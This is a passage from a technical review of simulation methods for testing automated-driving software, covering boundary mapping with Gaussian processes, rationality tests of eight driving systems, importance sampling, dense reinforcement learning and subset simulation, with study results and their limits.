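| C | 1.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.76 | −0.55 |

If A and B are the only candidates, both versions choose A. B is more uncertain, but it would have to be three standard deviations worse than predicted to fail. When C is available, the original rule chooses C, but GUARD's version still chooses A. A smaller factor keeps the runs closer to the predicted boundary and uses fewer of them to explore.

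A factor of 0.5 also fits GUARD's definition of its regions. The score is then positive when the chance of passing is between 31% and 69%, which is almost exactly the unknown region for α = 0.7. GUARD therefore favors runs whose result it would otherwise have to classify as unknown. The threshold affects which run is selected as much as the factor does. Tu and colleagues require a distance of at least 1 m, and with that threshold C would lie exactly on the boundary and be selected under both versions.

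For the first 200 runs, GUARD disregards the boundary and simulates wherever σ is largest, so that the kernel is fitted to varied data. For each later run, it draws 600 random candidates, adjusts the best 30 to raise their scores, and simulates the one with the highest score.

### Results in ten scenarios

Tu and colleagues tested GUARD with a motion planner in ten logical scenarios that test engineers based on NHTSA guidelines. The scenarios include cut-ins, a car ahead that brakes, lane changes and merges from a slip road, and each has five parameters. Every method could use 1,000 runs per scenario.

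The grid had four values per parameter, or 1,024 combinations, and the result of each run was applied to its whole box. HiddenGems, an earlier method, estimates the boundary as GUARD does, but it divides the parameter space into boxes, 7,776 of them in this test. Conformal inference, a statistical technique that attaches error rates to predictions, determined its own box sizes.

| Method | Space classified as safe or unsafe | Failing space identified | Share of the "safe" region that fails |
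|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 87.7% | 25.0% | 18.9% |
| Every pair | 92.2% | 24.3% | 18.2% |
| Every triple | 92.4% | 22.5% | 20.9% |
| HiddenGems | 72.8% | 14.8% | 16.0% |
| Conformal inference | 89.6% | 16.6% | 23.8% |
| GUARD | 94.3% | 58.9% | 5.9% |

GUARD is clearly the best method in the table, but it still misses 41% of the failing space. The averages suggest that it leaves roughly 16% of that space unknown and wrongly puts about 25% in the safe region. One combination in seventeen in the safe region fails, so the region is a useful guide for developers but a poor basis for approving a vehicle. A higher α would reduce these misclassifications but enlarge the unknown region.

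The comparison may also favour GUARD. To save computing time, Tu and colleagues simulated each scenario once on a fine grid, filled the gaps by linear interpolation, and tested every method on this approximation. The interpolation removed any narrow pockets of failures between the grid points, which are the failures a Gaussian process is most likely to miss. None of the baselines combined a Gaussian process with randomly placed runs, so the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the choice of runs. With only one or two parameters, the box methods also did well, because they could use small boxes without needing too many runs.

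GUARD can compare two versions of the software by overlaying their maps. When the researchers made the planner more aggressive, the unsafe share of the space rose from 18.5% to 24.0%. Any point in the region that had changed from safe to unsafe could serve as a test. In one such test, the ego vehicle, a truck, moved into a lane that other vehicles were joining from a slip road. The truck crashed with the aggressive planner but not with the original.

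### The boundary or the worst case

Bayesian optimisation usually uses a Gaussian process too, but it searches for the worst result instead of the boundary. After the runs at 8, 11 and 14 m/s, it would probably try the highest speed in the range, where the impact is hardest. A method that maps the boundary would choose a speed between 8 and 11 m/s.

Tu and colleagues tested three rules from Bayesian optimisation in GUARD. These identified 49% to 52% of the failing space, compared with 59% for straddle. The researchers suggest the gap was not larger because the failing regions were so small that even the worst cases lay near a boundary.

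*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) tests a planner that follows or overtakes a slower car on a straight road. The planner treats collision avoidance as an absolute constraint, so the car never hit the other one, but sometimes it drove off the road or the planner found no valid plan. A grid of 1,331 runs over the two speeds and the initial distance produced 56 failures where the car left the road and 52 where the planner found no valid plan.

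Each search began with 15 runs from a Latin hypercube and stopped when it had found one failure of each kind, or after 150 runs. The best rule was Thompson sampling, which draws a random function consistent with the results so far and tests the point where that function has its worst value. It found both kinds in every search, usually within 100 runs. A greedier rule, which picks the point most likely to give a worse result than any so far, missed one kind in 5 of 10 searches when the score was the car's sideways movement. It kept returning to the first failures it had found.

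Adding wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane increased the grid to 19,800 runs, of which 6,174 ended off the road and 720 produced no plan. One search that used only sideways movement as its score needed 472 runs to find one that produced no plan. Alternating between the two kinds of score made the searches more reliable.

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method is up to two orders of magnitude more efficient than the grid, but the grid maps the whole space, while their search stops at the first failure of each kind. Random draws from the same grids would have found both kinds after about 37 runs on average with three parameters and about 28 with six. Every six-parameter search began with 30 runs, which is already more than random sampling would have needed on average. The study is good evidence that a greedy rule can miss a whole type of failure, but it gives no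 reason to prefer Bayesian optimisation to random sampling for this planner.

Bayesian optimisation can also provide more than a worst case. In the Karlsruhe doctoral thesis *Exploration and Cluster-Based Analysis of Simulated Logical Scenarios*, Schütt used it to find critical areas without running a grid, then used the trained model to state how certain the results were.

### SCOUT: predicting which conflicts a fleet has met

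GUARD maps one logical scenario at a time, so it cannot show that a whole type of scenario is missing from the tests. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) can help with that. It uses a different kind of surrogate model to estimate which types of conflict occur in recordings from Nuro's fleet of automated vehicles. Its 68 conflict types, such as a car turning across another's path, come from an American study of ordinary drivers.

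A person needs 10 to 15 minutes to label one scene of about ten seconds. The researchers trained a large model that reads images and text on 8,000 labelled scenes, and had it label 80,000 more. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller neural network, to predict those labels from data that the vehicle's perception software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds per scene, while the large model takes 69.4. On one processor, all 90,000 scenes would take SCOUT about 8 days and the large model about 72.

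SCOUT was slightly less accurate than the large model, with an average F1 score of 0.80 compared with 0.84. A simple statistical model using the same data scored 0.58. However, the reference labels came mostly from an automated tool designed by experts, so the scores partly measure agreement with that tool.

Errors also matter more for coverage than these averages suggest, because a single false label is enough to make a rare conflict look covered when the fleet has never met it. Yildiz and colleagues report that 45 of the 68 types were heavily imbalanced, so an engineer should check the few scenes behind each rare type by hand. SCOUT's labels also do not show whether the vehicle handled the conflict well.

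### Critical-configuration tests

GUARD assumes that nearby parameter values give similar results, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The AutoFuzz collision that disappeared when the car ahead drove 1 m/s faster or slower is evidence against this assumption. A thousand runs spread evenly over five parameters cover only about four values of each, so they could easily miss a failure that narrow.

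Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, developed a method that can reveal such irregularities. They place the ego vehicle where it has to give way, for example at a yield sign. Another vehicle approaches on the main road at the speed limit, and a third stands still beyond the crossing. The ego vehicle starts at the last point from which it can still stop. It can wait, which is always safe, or it can accelerate and cross. Crossing is safe only if two conditions hold:

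distance of the approaching vehicle ≥ speed limit × time the ego vehicle needs to clear the crossing

distance of the stationary vehicle ≥ braking distance from the speed the ego vehicle has reached by then

For example, Apollo needs 6.1 m to stop when travelling at 5 m/s. If the crossing is 24 m long, Apollo has to travel about 30 m to clear it, which takes 3.8 seconds and brings it to 11.1 m/s. At a speed limit of 80 km/h, the approaching vehicle covers 84 m in that time, so it must be at least that far away. The stationary vehicle must be about 20 m beyond the crossing. These two distances define the critical configuration, the hardest case in which crossing is still possible. The researchers test configurations around it and use smaller steps wherever the system changes from waiting to crossing.

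Every such test has a safe solution by construction, which is an advantage over many search programs. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* cites a manual check in which other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 accidents that AV-Fuzzer had produced. The tests also avoid lucky passes. For example, if two vehicles approach a merge at the same speed from distances that differ by more than 10 m, they may never come close, however carelessly the ego vehicle drives.

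### Rationality in eight driving systems

Li, Sifakis and colleagues call a driving system "rational" if passing a difficult test means that it also passes every easier one. In the yield-sign example, a test gets easier when the approaching vehicle or the stationary vehicle is further away. If a system were rational, one pass at the critical configuration would show that it also passes all the easier cases, so a tester would need very few runs.

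Apollo broke this rule in a merge from a standstill with the approaching vehicle 90 m away, where more room ahead made the result worse. When the stationary vehicle was 5 to 30 m past the merge, Apollo merged safely. At 35 to 85 m, Apollo waited. At every tested distance from 90 m upwards, Apollo pulled out and hit the approaching vehicle.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, repeated the tests with four end-to-end systems. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* combines these results with those for four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware and the driving programs built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators.

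The percentages in the middle four columns are the share of tests in which the system failed close to the change from waiting to crossing. "Stuck" means the system never went ahead from a given starting state, however much room it had, and "fails" means it failed whatever the positions of the other vehicles. The last column shows failures in tests that were easier than ones the system had passed.

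| System | Merge | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights | Failures in easier tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% | 3.9% (lane change) |
| Autoware | 18.0% | Stuck, 4 of 4 starts | 61.2% | 16.7% | None |
| CARLA | 9.0% | 17.5%; stuck, 2 of 4 starts | 47.5% | Stuck, 2 of 4 starts | None |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | Fails, 4 of 4 starts | None |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% | 1.7% (merge), 3.8% (lane change) |
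| MILE | 9.5% | Stuck, 2 of 2 starts | 60.3% | 16.0% | 7.3% (traffic lights) |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | Stuck, 2 of 2 starts | 71.5% | Stuck, 2 of 2 starts | 4.2% (merge) |
| LMDrive | 2.5% | Stuck, 2 of 2 starts | Fails, 2 of 2 starts | Fails, 2 of 2 starts | 4.9% (merge) |

Apollo also waited needlessly in 12.7% of the merge tests, although it had gone ahead in harder ones. LMDrive sometimes took the wrong road at a crossing. In one merge, it pulled out ahead of a vehicle 35 m away but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, which should have made no difference.

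The tests cluster around the most difficult cases, so the percentages are not failure rates in traffic. The yield-sign figures may also make the driving look worse than it was, because a run in the 2024 tests failed if two vehicles were inside the 24 m crossing at the same time, even if they did not touch.

Apollo and all four end-to-end systems failed the rationality test, making five failures among the eight systems. Random variation probably doesn't explain Apollo's failure, because Li and colleagues had made its runs repeatable. End-to-end systems are less predictable, so some of their odd failures may be due to chance.

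GUARD does not need a system to be rational, because a Gaussian process can represent a region of failures surrounded by passes, as long as the region is wide enough for a run to fall in or near it. GUARD would have no difficulty with Apollo's merge, where failures fill the whole range beyond 90 m. It would have difficulty with small, scattered regions of failure, and the table does not show how large the failure regions were.

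### Determinacy and the state of the brakes

The second property is "determinacy". A system is determinate if, after completing a manoeuvre in one test, it also completes it in a test that starts partway through. This differs from always giving the same result for the same input. None of the eight systems was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was when braking.

Apollo needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. Once it has slowed to 15 m/s during that stop, it needs another 20.4 m. But if a test starts at 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 m. The same two distances from 15 m/s are 23.6 m and 29.8 m for Autoware, and 13.8 m and 15.8 m for CARLA.

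Most of the 11.3 m difference between 20.4 m and 31.7 m comes from Apollo's limit on how quickly it can brake harder. It increases its braking by at most 4 m/s² each second, so it takes 1.5 seconds to reach its maximum of 6 m/s². This has about the same effect as a 0.75-second delay, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 11 m. Real brakes also take time to build up. A car that is already braking hard is therefore in a different state from one that is about to brake, even at the same speed and place, so a tester could remove much of the inconsistency by adding the initial acceleration to the scenario's parameters.

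CARLA's driving program crossed safely in one test that began at 5 m/s. When the researchers started a new test from the point 2.7 m into the same manoeuvre, with every vehicle at the position and speed it had reached by then, the program accelerated more slowly and crashed. Starting simulations just before the critical moment saves computing time, but it may therefore produce failures that would not occur on a complete journey, or miss ones that would.

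*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* concludes that current methods cannot provide strong enough guarantees, and that developers should design systems to be rational and determinate. The results support the narrower conclusion that a tester cannot assume a system that passes the hardest case will pass easier ones. An estimate based on many runs drawn from realistic traffic does not need that assumption. The eight systems are research software, openly available software or simulator components, so the results provide little evidence about irregularities in commercial systems. Developers could run the same tests on their own systems, since the tests need only a few vehicles and the car's braking and acceleration figures.

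### What repeated runs can repair

Even the same parameter values can give different results, as Waymo's repeated evaluations and the studies of flaky tests showed. Valle and colleagues list possible causes in their robot tests, including rounding in the physics calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, a neural network's response time and message delays.

Averaging repeated runs reduces the random variation in a measured distance. If the clearance in a scenario has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, the average of four runs has a standard error of 0.2 m, and the average of sixteen has one of 0.1 m. However, repeats leave fewer runs for testing other parameter combinations. With 1,000 runs, a tester who runs each combination three times can try 333 combinations of five parameters, enough for a grid with just over three values per parameter instead of four. GUARD can avoid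 some of these repeats because its Gaussian process includes a noise term and can average over neighbouring runs.

However, averages can hide failures. Suppose a car clears a pedestrian by 4 m in seven of ten runs and collides in the other three, which are scored as −1 m of clearance. The average clearance is 2.5 m, well above Tu and colleagues' threshold of 1 m, although the car hits the pedestrian 30% of the time. Taking the median of three runs, as CoCoMagic does, would pass this scenario 78% of the time. The chance of seeing no collision is 34% in three runs and 3% in ten. For such scenarios, a tester should record how often the car fails and model that probability directly. Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, used a Gaussian process to classify runs in this way for a car approaching a traffic jam.

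Repetition does not correct an error that occurs in every run. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA does not record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it placed in the scene. If a pedestrian is missing from all ten repeats, all ten may pass. A second simulator might reveal the problem. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* describes a method that searches in two simulators and prioritizes results that match in both. This makes the reported failures more trustworthy, but it can give lower priority to a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

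Testers can also remove the causes of the variation. Li and colleagues fixed the random numbers in CARLA's driving program, switched off parallel processing in Apollo and made Autoware's components run in a strict order. This made their results repeatable, but the modified Autoware shows only one of the behaviours that the original can produce. If a crash happens only when two messages arrive in a different order from the one in the modified version, repeating the test there will not find it.

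## Dense reinforcement learning: estimating how often crashes occur

A map of failing parameter values does not show how often each situation arises on the road. To get a crash rate, testers also need P(x), the probability that natural traffic produces run x. The crash probability is the sum of P(x) over all runs that end in a crash. Waymo does not weight its collision avoidance scenarios this way, so those tests cannot be used to estimate a crash rate.

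The simplest way to estimate the sum is to draw runs at random from a model of measured traffic, as Waymo does in SimulationCity, and count the crashes.

### The cost of plain random sampling

With N runs and a crash probability of p per run, testers expect Np crashes, and the count varies from test to test by about √(Np). The relative standard error is therefore about 1/√(Np). To bring it down to ε, they need

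N ≈ 1 / (pε²)

If p is one in a million, an error of 10% requires 1 / (0.000001 × 0.01) = 100 million runs. Those runs would contain about 100 crashes, which is the number needed for a 10% error however rare crashes are. If each run covers 30 seconds and the simulator works in real time, the test takes 833,000 processor-hours, or five weeks on a thousand processors.

Estimating the crash rate takes more runs as the software improves, since halving the rate doubles the number needed. Developers also need a new estimate for every release, and *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (2024) concludes that plain sampling takes too much computation to repeat regularly when the software performs near human level. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), even millions of runs with the real driving software take a long time on a computing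 cluster, so testers need methods designed for rare events.

### Importance sampling

One such method is importance sampling. Testers make dangerous behaviour more common than it is on the road and then correct for having done so. Let C(x) be 1 if run x ends in a crash and 0 if it does not, and let q(x) be the probability of run x in the altered traffic. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

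p = Σ P(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is an average over runs drawn from q. Testers can therefore simulate the altered traffic and count each crash as the run's weight, P(x)/q(x), instead of 1.

In a constructed example, the ego vehicle follows another car. The car ahead brakes hard in one of every 10,000 runs, and the ego vehicle hits it in 1% of those runs, so the crash probability p is one in a million. The testers make the car ahead brake hard in half of all runs.

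| Car ahead | Natural probability | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes hard | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| Does not brake hard | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

In 20,000 runs, the car ahead brakes hard about 10,000 times and the ego vehicle crashes about 100 times. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, which is one in a million. It has the same 10% error as the plain estimate but needs one five-thousandth of the runs.

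### How one weight can ruin the estimate

Suppose the ego vehicle has a second fault that the testers do not know about. In one in a million ordinary runs, it hits the car ahead even though that car has not braked hard. The true crash probability is now two in a million.

The 20,000 runs include about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the second kind of crash has a 1% chance of appearing. In 99% of tests it doesn't appear, and the estimate stays at about one in a million, half the true value, while the calculated error is still 10%. If the crash does appear, its weight of 2 adds 2 / 20,000, or 100 in a million, to the estimate, which is then about 50 times the true value.

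This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests is correct. A developer runs the test only once, though, and that single estimate can still be far off. The method is unbiased only if q gives some probability to every crash that can happen in natural traffic. If the testers had made the car ahead brake hard in every run, the second crash could never have appeared, and even the average would have been wrong. To keep the error small, testers also have to sample every important kind of crash often enough, so they have to find those kinds first.

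### Shifting the traffic on a Californian motorway

*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016) applied importance sampling to one vehicle following another. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to driving systems with neural networks that process sensor data. In the simulation, the ego vehicle shared about 2 km of Interstate 80 with five other vehicles, and neural networks trained on recordings of traffic there controlled the other vehicles.

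The ideal sampling distribution q would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the crash probability p, and one run would give the exact answer. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing p, so O'Kelly and colleagues approached it in steps with the cross-entropy method. In each round, they simulated 5,000 runs, selected the most dangerous 1%, and shifted the sampling distribution towards those runs, giving more influence to those more likely in natural traffic. After 100 rounds, the other vehicles tended to box in the ego vehicle, and those behind it drove 20% faster.

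A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. The table gives the estimates per million runs, with standard errors, for a system that drives using a laser scanner.

| Method | Runs | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.19 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,330 ± 32 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 1,320 ± 115 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,080 ± 95 |

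Plain sampling would need about 2.5 times as many runs as importance sampling to estimate the rarer event with the same error. Importance sampling helps little with the more common event, and its estimate there is 19% below the result of the long plain-sampling test, a difference that would rarely arise by chance.

The comparison also leaves out the 500,000 runs used to learn the sampling distribution. If the testers had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error for the rarer event would have been about 4.5 per million, half that of importance sampling. Learning the distribution is worth the extra runs only if testers reuse it or if the event is much rarer. O'Kelly and colleagues reported that their method produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling, with the largest gains for the rarest ones.

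The sampling distribution covered about 500 numbers, 404 of them weights in the neural network that drove the other vehicles. Altering so many was one obstacle to larger gains, because they had to restrict the search to keep the importance weights numerically stable.

The same difficulty arises when testers alter behaviour step by step, because the weight of a run is the product of one factor per step. If a test doubles the probability of a manoeuvre at 20 steps, a run in which all 20 manoeuvres happen has a weight of 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. Other runs in the same test have weights above 1, and a few of them can dominate the estimate.

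### Background vehicles that learn when to be dangerous

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) avoided this by altering as little as possible. Their University of Michigan study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, appeared in *Nature*.

Every tenth of a second, each background vehicle changes lanes to the left, changes lanes to the right, or chooses one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². Recordings of Michigan drivers supply the natural probability of each choice in the current situation. A separate calculation estimates the risk of a crash within the next second and identifies the most threatening vehicle and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability that this vehicle carries out that manoeuvre. All other vehicles behave naturally, so they contribute a factor of 1 to the weight.

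For example, suppose a driver alongside the ego vehicle would naturally cut in with probability 0.0001, and the network raises this to 0.02. If the driver cuts in, the run's weight is multiplied by 0.0001 / 0.02 = 0.005. If not, it is multiplied by 0.9999 / 0.98, or about 1.02.

The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts them according to a score. A run without a crash scores zero. A crash brings a penalty, which is the product of two weights:

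score = −(weight under the network's current policy) × (weight under the policy that generated the run)

The program penalises crashes even though it is meant to cause them. The penalty is large when the current network would rarely have produced the crash, as with the second fault in the constructed example, and small when the network makes the crash likely. Reducing the average penalty is mathematically the same as reducing the variance of the estimated crash rate.

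However, if the network generates its own training runs, it can avoid the score's penalty by never attempting the manoeuvre that leads to the crash. When Feng and colleagues trained it this way, the resulting test underestimated how often the ego vehicle crashed, even though the rising crash rate during training had looked like progress. They therefore generated all training runs with a fixed policy, in which the most threatening vehicle carries out its dangerous manoeuvre with a probability of 1%.

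### Why training uses only the critical moments

Reinforcement learning depends on identifying which decisions led to the final score. In ordinary traffic, almost none of them matter, because a distant car's actions in the next tenth of a second don't change the chance of a crash. Those steps still add random noise to the training signal, which makes the effects of the few steps that matter hard to detect.

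Dense reinforcement learning deletes the non-critical steps and joins the remaining ones. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in from the right and made the ego vehicle brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle moved over from behind and caused a collision. The method removes the 28 steps between the two manoeuvres, so the training links them directly.

Feng and colleagues proved that deleting these steps leaves the average training signal unchanged. They also showed that the signal's variance shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of steps that remain, under an assumption they consider valid early in training. As a demonstration, they trained a network to control the eight nearest vehicles and cause as many crashes as possible. The dense method discarded 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all steps. The network trained this way learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement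 learning made no progress.

### The speed-up and the agreement with plain sampling

The next table shows how many runs each method needed before the 90% confidence interval was within 30% of the estimated crash rate. Plain sampling needs about 30 crashes to reach that precision.

| Simulated drive | Plain sampling | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m on a two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
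| 4 km on a three-lane motorway | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km on a three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |

These figures count only test runs and omit the training, for which the researchers used 500 processor cores. But they could reuse the trained traffic without retraining it, and with it they tested a second model of an automated car about a thousand times faster than with plain sampling.

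To check that the faster method gives the same answer, Feng and colleagues ran both methods at length on the 400 m drive. Plain sampling produced 1.58 crashes per ten million runs. In the trained traffic, the ego vehicle crashed in 3.21 runs per thousand, about 20,000 times as often. Once they had weighted every crash, the two methods agreed, within the precision of the test, on the crash rate, the types of crash, the speed differences at impact and the distances in near misses.

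The small number of crashes in the plain sample limits this check. Its 234 million runs contained only about 37 crashes, compared with about 10,000 in the trained traffic, so its standard error is about 16%. There are also few crashes of each type. The agreement is good evidence against a large error, but the check could not detect a bias of 10% or 15%.

The method also depends on how well the risk calculation predicts where the system under test will fail. A system that fails in unexpected situations may crash while the background traffic behaves naturally, which produces the rare crashes with large weights. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this by adapting the traffic during the test when the vehicle behaves differently from the model used to prepare the test.

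### A real car among virtual ones

Feng and colleagues also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ driven by Autoware, on a 4 km motorway loop and on Mcity, an urban test track in Michigan. The other vehicles existed only in SUMO, the traffic simulator, so colliding with them caused no damage. Radio transmitters beside the track sent the simulated vehicles' positions to the car and returned the car's position to the simulator, with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The Lincoln braked and swerved in response to the simulated traffic.

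The crash-rate estimate reached the required precision after 156 tests on the motorway loop and 117 at Mcity. The researchers calculated that plain sampling would have taken 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many.

That figure is much higher than in the simulations, but the traffic also differed. With the full traffic model, the team would have had to drive about 10,000 loops, so it used a simpler model with some randomness added. The resulting crash rates apply to this simplified traffic, not to the behaviour recorded in Michigan. Nobody could check these rates against plain sampling on the track. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles directly, so the tests did not measure how often it would fail to detect another vehicle.

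### Subset simulation

Subset simulation instead splits one rare event into several common ones. A probability of one in a million is the product of six factors of one tenth. Testers first simulate 10,000 ordinary runs and keep the 1,000 that came closest to a crash. They then make small random changes to those runs until they have 10,000 that are at least as dangerous, keep the closest 1,000 again, and repeat. Each level contributes one factor of one tenth, so about 60,000 runs can reach a one-in-a-million event. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to measure that event's probability with a 10% error.

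The random changes must preserve the natural proportions of the runs within each level. Markov chain Monte Carlo does this by accepting or rejecting each change according to how likely the altered run is in natural traffic. The estimate needs no importance weights, so no single run can dominate it. But the runs at each level are altered copies of a few earlier runs, so they are not independent. Kanjilal and Bect (2026) warn in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* that the copies can get trapped in one failure region, which makes the estimate inaccurate if there are others. Their version keeps runs in several directions in parameter space.

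In 2025, Ji and colleagues combined subset simulation with an adaptive form of Markov chain Monte Carlo to find rare failures in recorded car-following traffic. Song and colleagues included it among the 17 methods they presented to engineers at a car manufacturer, who already used similar ones.

*Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) provides a rare check against a long plain test. The researchers, who work at the Swedish driving-software developer Zenseact, fitted a statistical model with 15 parameters to 12,443 recorded cut-ins and used it to test an adaptive cruise control with emergency braking. The table shows the probability per cut-in of injuries at or above two levels of the injury scale.

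| Injury | Subset simulation | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 21 per million | 6.6 per million |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 per million | 0.53 per million |
| Runs | About 96,000 | 193 million |

Subset simulation used 2,000 times fewer runs but overestimated the two probabilities by factors of 3.2 and 4.2. The results varied by only about 12% across 36 repetitions, so a developer without the plain test would have had no reason to suspect the error. Gyllenhammar and colleagues suggest that the overestimates may arise because the formula for injury risk is unreliable at very low and very high impact speeds, but they have not established the cause.

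The plain test was possible only because the researchers had limited the system's view to 30 m. With its full range, the system failed so rarely that a comparison would have taken several billion runs. Testers can therefore check these methods only on systems that fail fairly often, not on the safer systems they most want to measure.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing also uses probabilities, but its goal is to find the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Researchers developed it for aircraft collision avoidance systems, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applies it to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances, such as the pedestrians' movements. It receives a reward for causing a collision and a penalty for using improbable disturbances, so it learns to cause collisions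 with the most probable disturbances it can find.

This helps an engineer decide which fault to repair first. A collision that requires only one pedestrian to be slightly late is more likely than one that requires three people to behave very unusually at once, so it deserves attention first. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* adds that the most useful failures to find are likely in traffic and unlike those already found.

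The crash rate, however, depends on all possible failures, not only the most likely one. Suppose the most likely failure has a probability of one in 100 million, and 10,000 other sequences that end in a crash each have a probability of one in a billion. The total crash probability is then about one in 100,000, and the most likely failure accounts for 0.1% of it. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) estimates this total with importance sampling in which the probability of each disturbance depends on the current situation.

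### The model of natural traffic

Every crash rate estimate in these studies depends on P, the model of natural traffic. If the car ahead in the constructed example really brakes hard in one run out of 5,000, rather than the one in 10,000 set by P, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. More runs would narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number, because the interval covers only sampling error.

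Ordinary recordings contain little information about the rare behaviour that leads to crashes. Suppose the accelerations in a set of recordings average zero with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². An engineer might describe them with a normal curve or with a logistic curve that has the same standard deviation and looks similar near the centre. The probability of braking harder than 6 m/s² is about one in a billion under the normal curve and one in 53,000 under the logistic curve. If crashes follow from such braking, the two estimates of the crash rate differ by a factor of about 19,000.

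Only recordings of hard braking can show which curve is right. If an event occurs once in 10,000 runs, testers need about a million recorded situations to measure its rate with an error of 10%. At 30 seconds each, that is 8,300 hours. For an event that occurs once in ten million runs, they need 8.3 million hours. So part of the effort that importance sampling saves in simulation goes into collecting traffic data. However, these data come from human drivers, and developers can reuse them for every release. Sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit now collect such data for simulations of Mcity, according to CCAT (2023), the transport research centre that helped fund the Michigan study.

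The published models have weaknesses of this kind. O'Kelly and colleagues learned the other drivers' behaviour from recordings but assumed the distributions of their starting positions and speeds. They acknowledge that the crash probability is meaningful only if testers can estimate the natural distribution. In the Zenseact study, the fitted model allowed "cut-ins" in which the other car did not start in the next lane, and the search for severe injuries exploited this flaw. Methods that search for rare events will tend to find such flaws, since a model is least reliable where it has the fewest recordings.

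Feng and colleagues had to replace SUMO's standard drivers because its developers designed them never to crash. They state that results in their recorded-traffic model can represent a vehicle's safety in the real world, but their comparison supports only the narrower claim that weighted and plain sampling agree within that model. The model also varies only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, so it leaves out crashes caused by rain or glare. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the results reflect real-world outcomes.

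Testers can correct an error in the traffic model without running new simulations. If new recordings show that hard braking is twice as common as they thought, they double the weight of the runs that contain it and add up the crashes again.

Comparisons between releases are also less sensitive to the model than the crash rate itself. If the old software crashes in 1% of hard-braking cases and the new software in 0.5%, the new software's crash rate from this cause is half the old one's, however often drivers brake hard. The comparison depends more on the model when the two versions fail in different situations. If the new software brakes better but sometimes hits cyclists, the developer has to know how common both situations are to tell which version is safer.

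## Simulated pedestrian crossings repeated on a test track

Even with a perfect model of traffic, simulated results can be wrong if the simulated car brakes, turns or detects people differently from the real one. The most direct check is to stage the same encounter on a closed track. Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), using a real car and a pedestrian dummy at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. They examined whether runs that fail in simulation also fail on the track, and how closely a simulated drive resembles a real one.

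### A hesitating pedestrian in Scenic

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses in front of it, stops partway and then walks on. The researchers wrote this in Scenic, a programming language for describing traffic scenes. A Scenic program lists the road users, their positions and their behaviour. Here the starting positions were fixed and three parameters had ranges:

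| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Time between the car setting off and the pedestrian starting to walk | 7 to 15 s |
| Distance walked before hesitating | 4 to 7 m |
| Length of the hesitation | 1 to 3 s |

Every value within a range was equally likely to be sampled, regardless of how often it occurs in traffic, so the share of runs that fail is not a crash rate.

VerifAI, a companion toolkit, draws concrete scenarios from the program, runs them in the simulator and checks each one against a pass/fail rule. It then saves the parameter values in one table for passes and another for failures. VerifAI can use the results of earlier runs to guide its search, but in this study it sampled at random.

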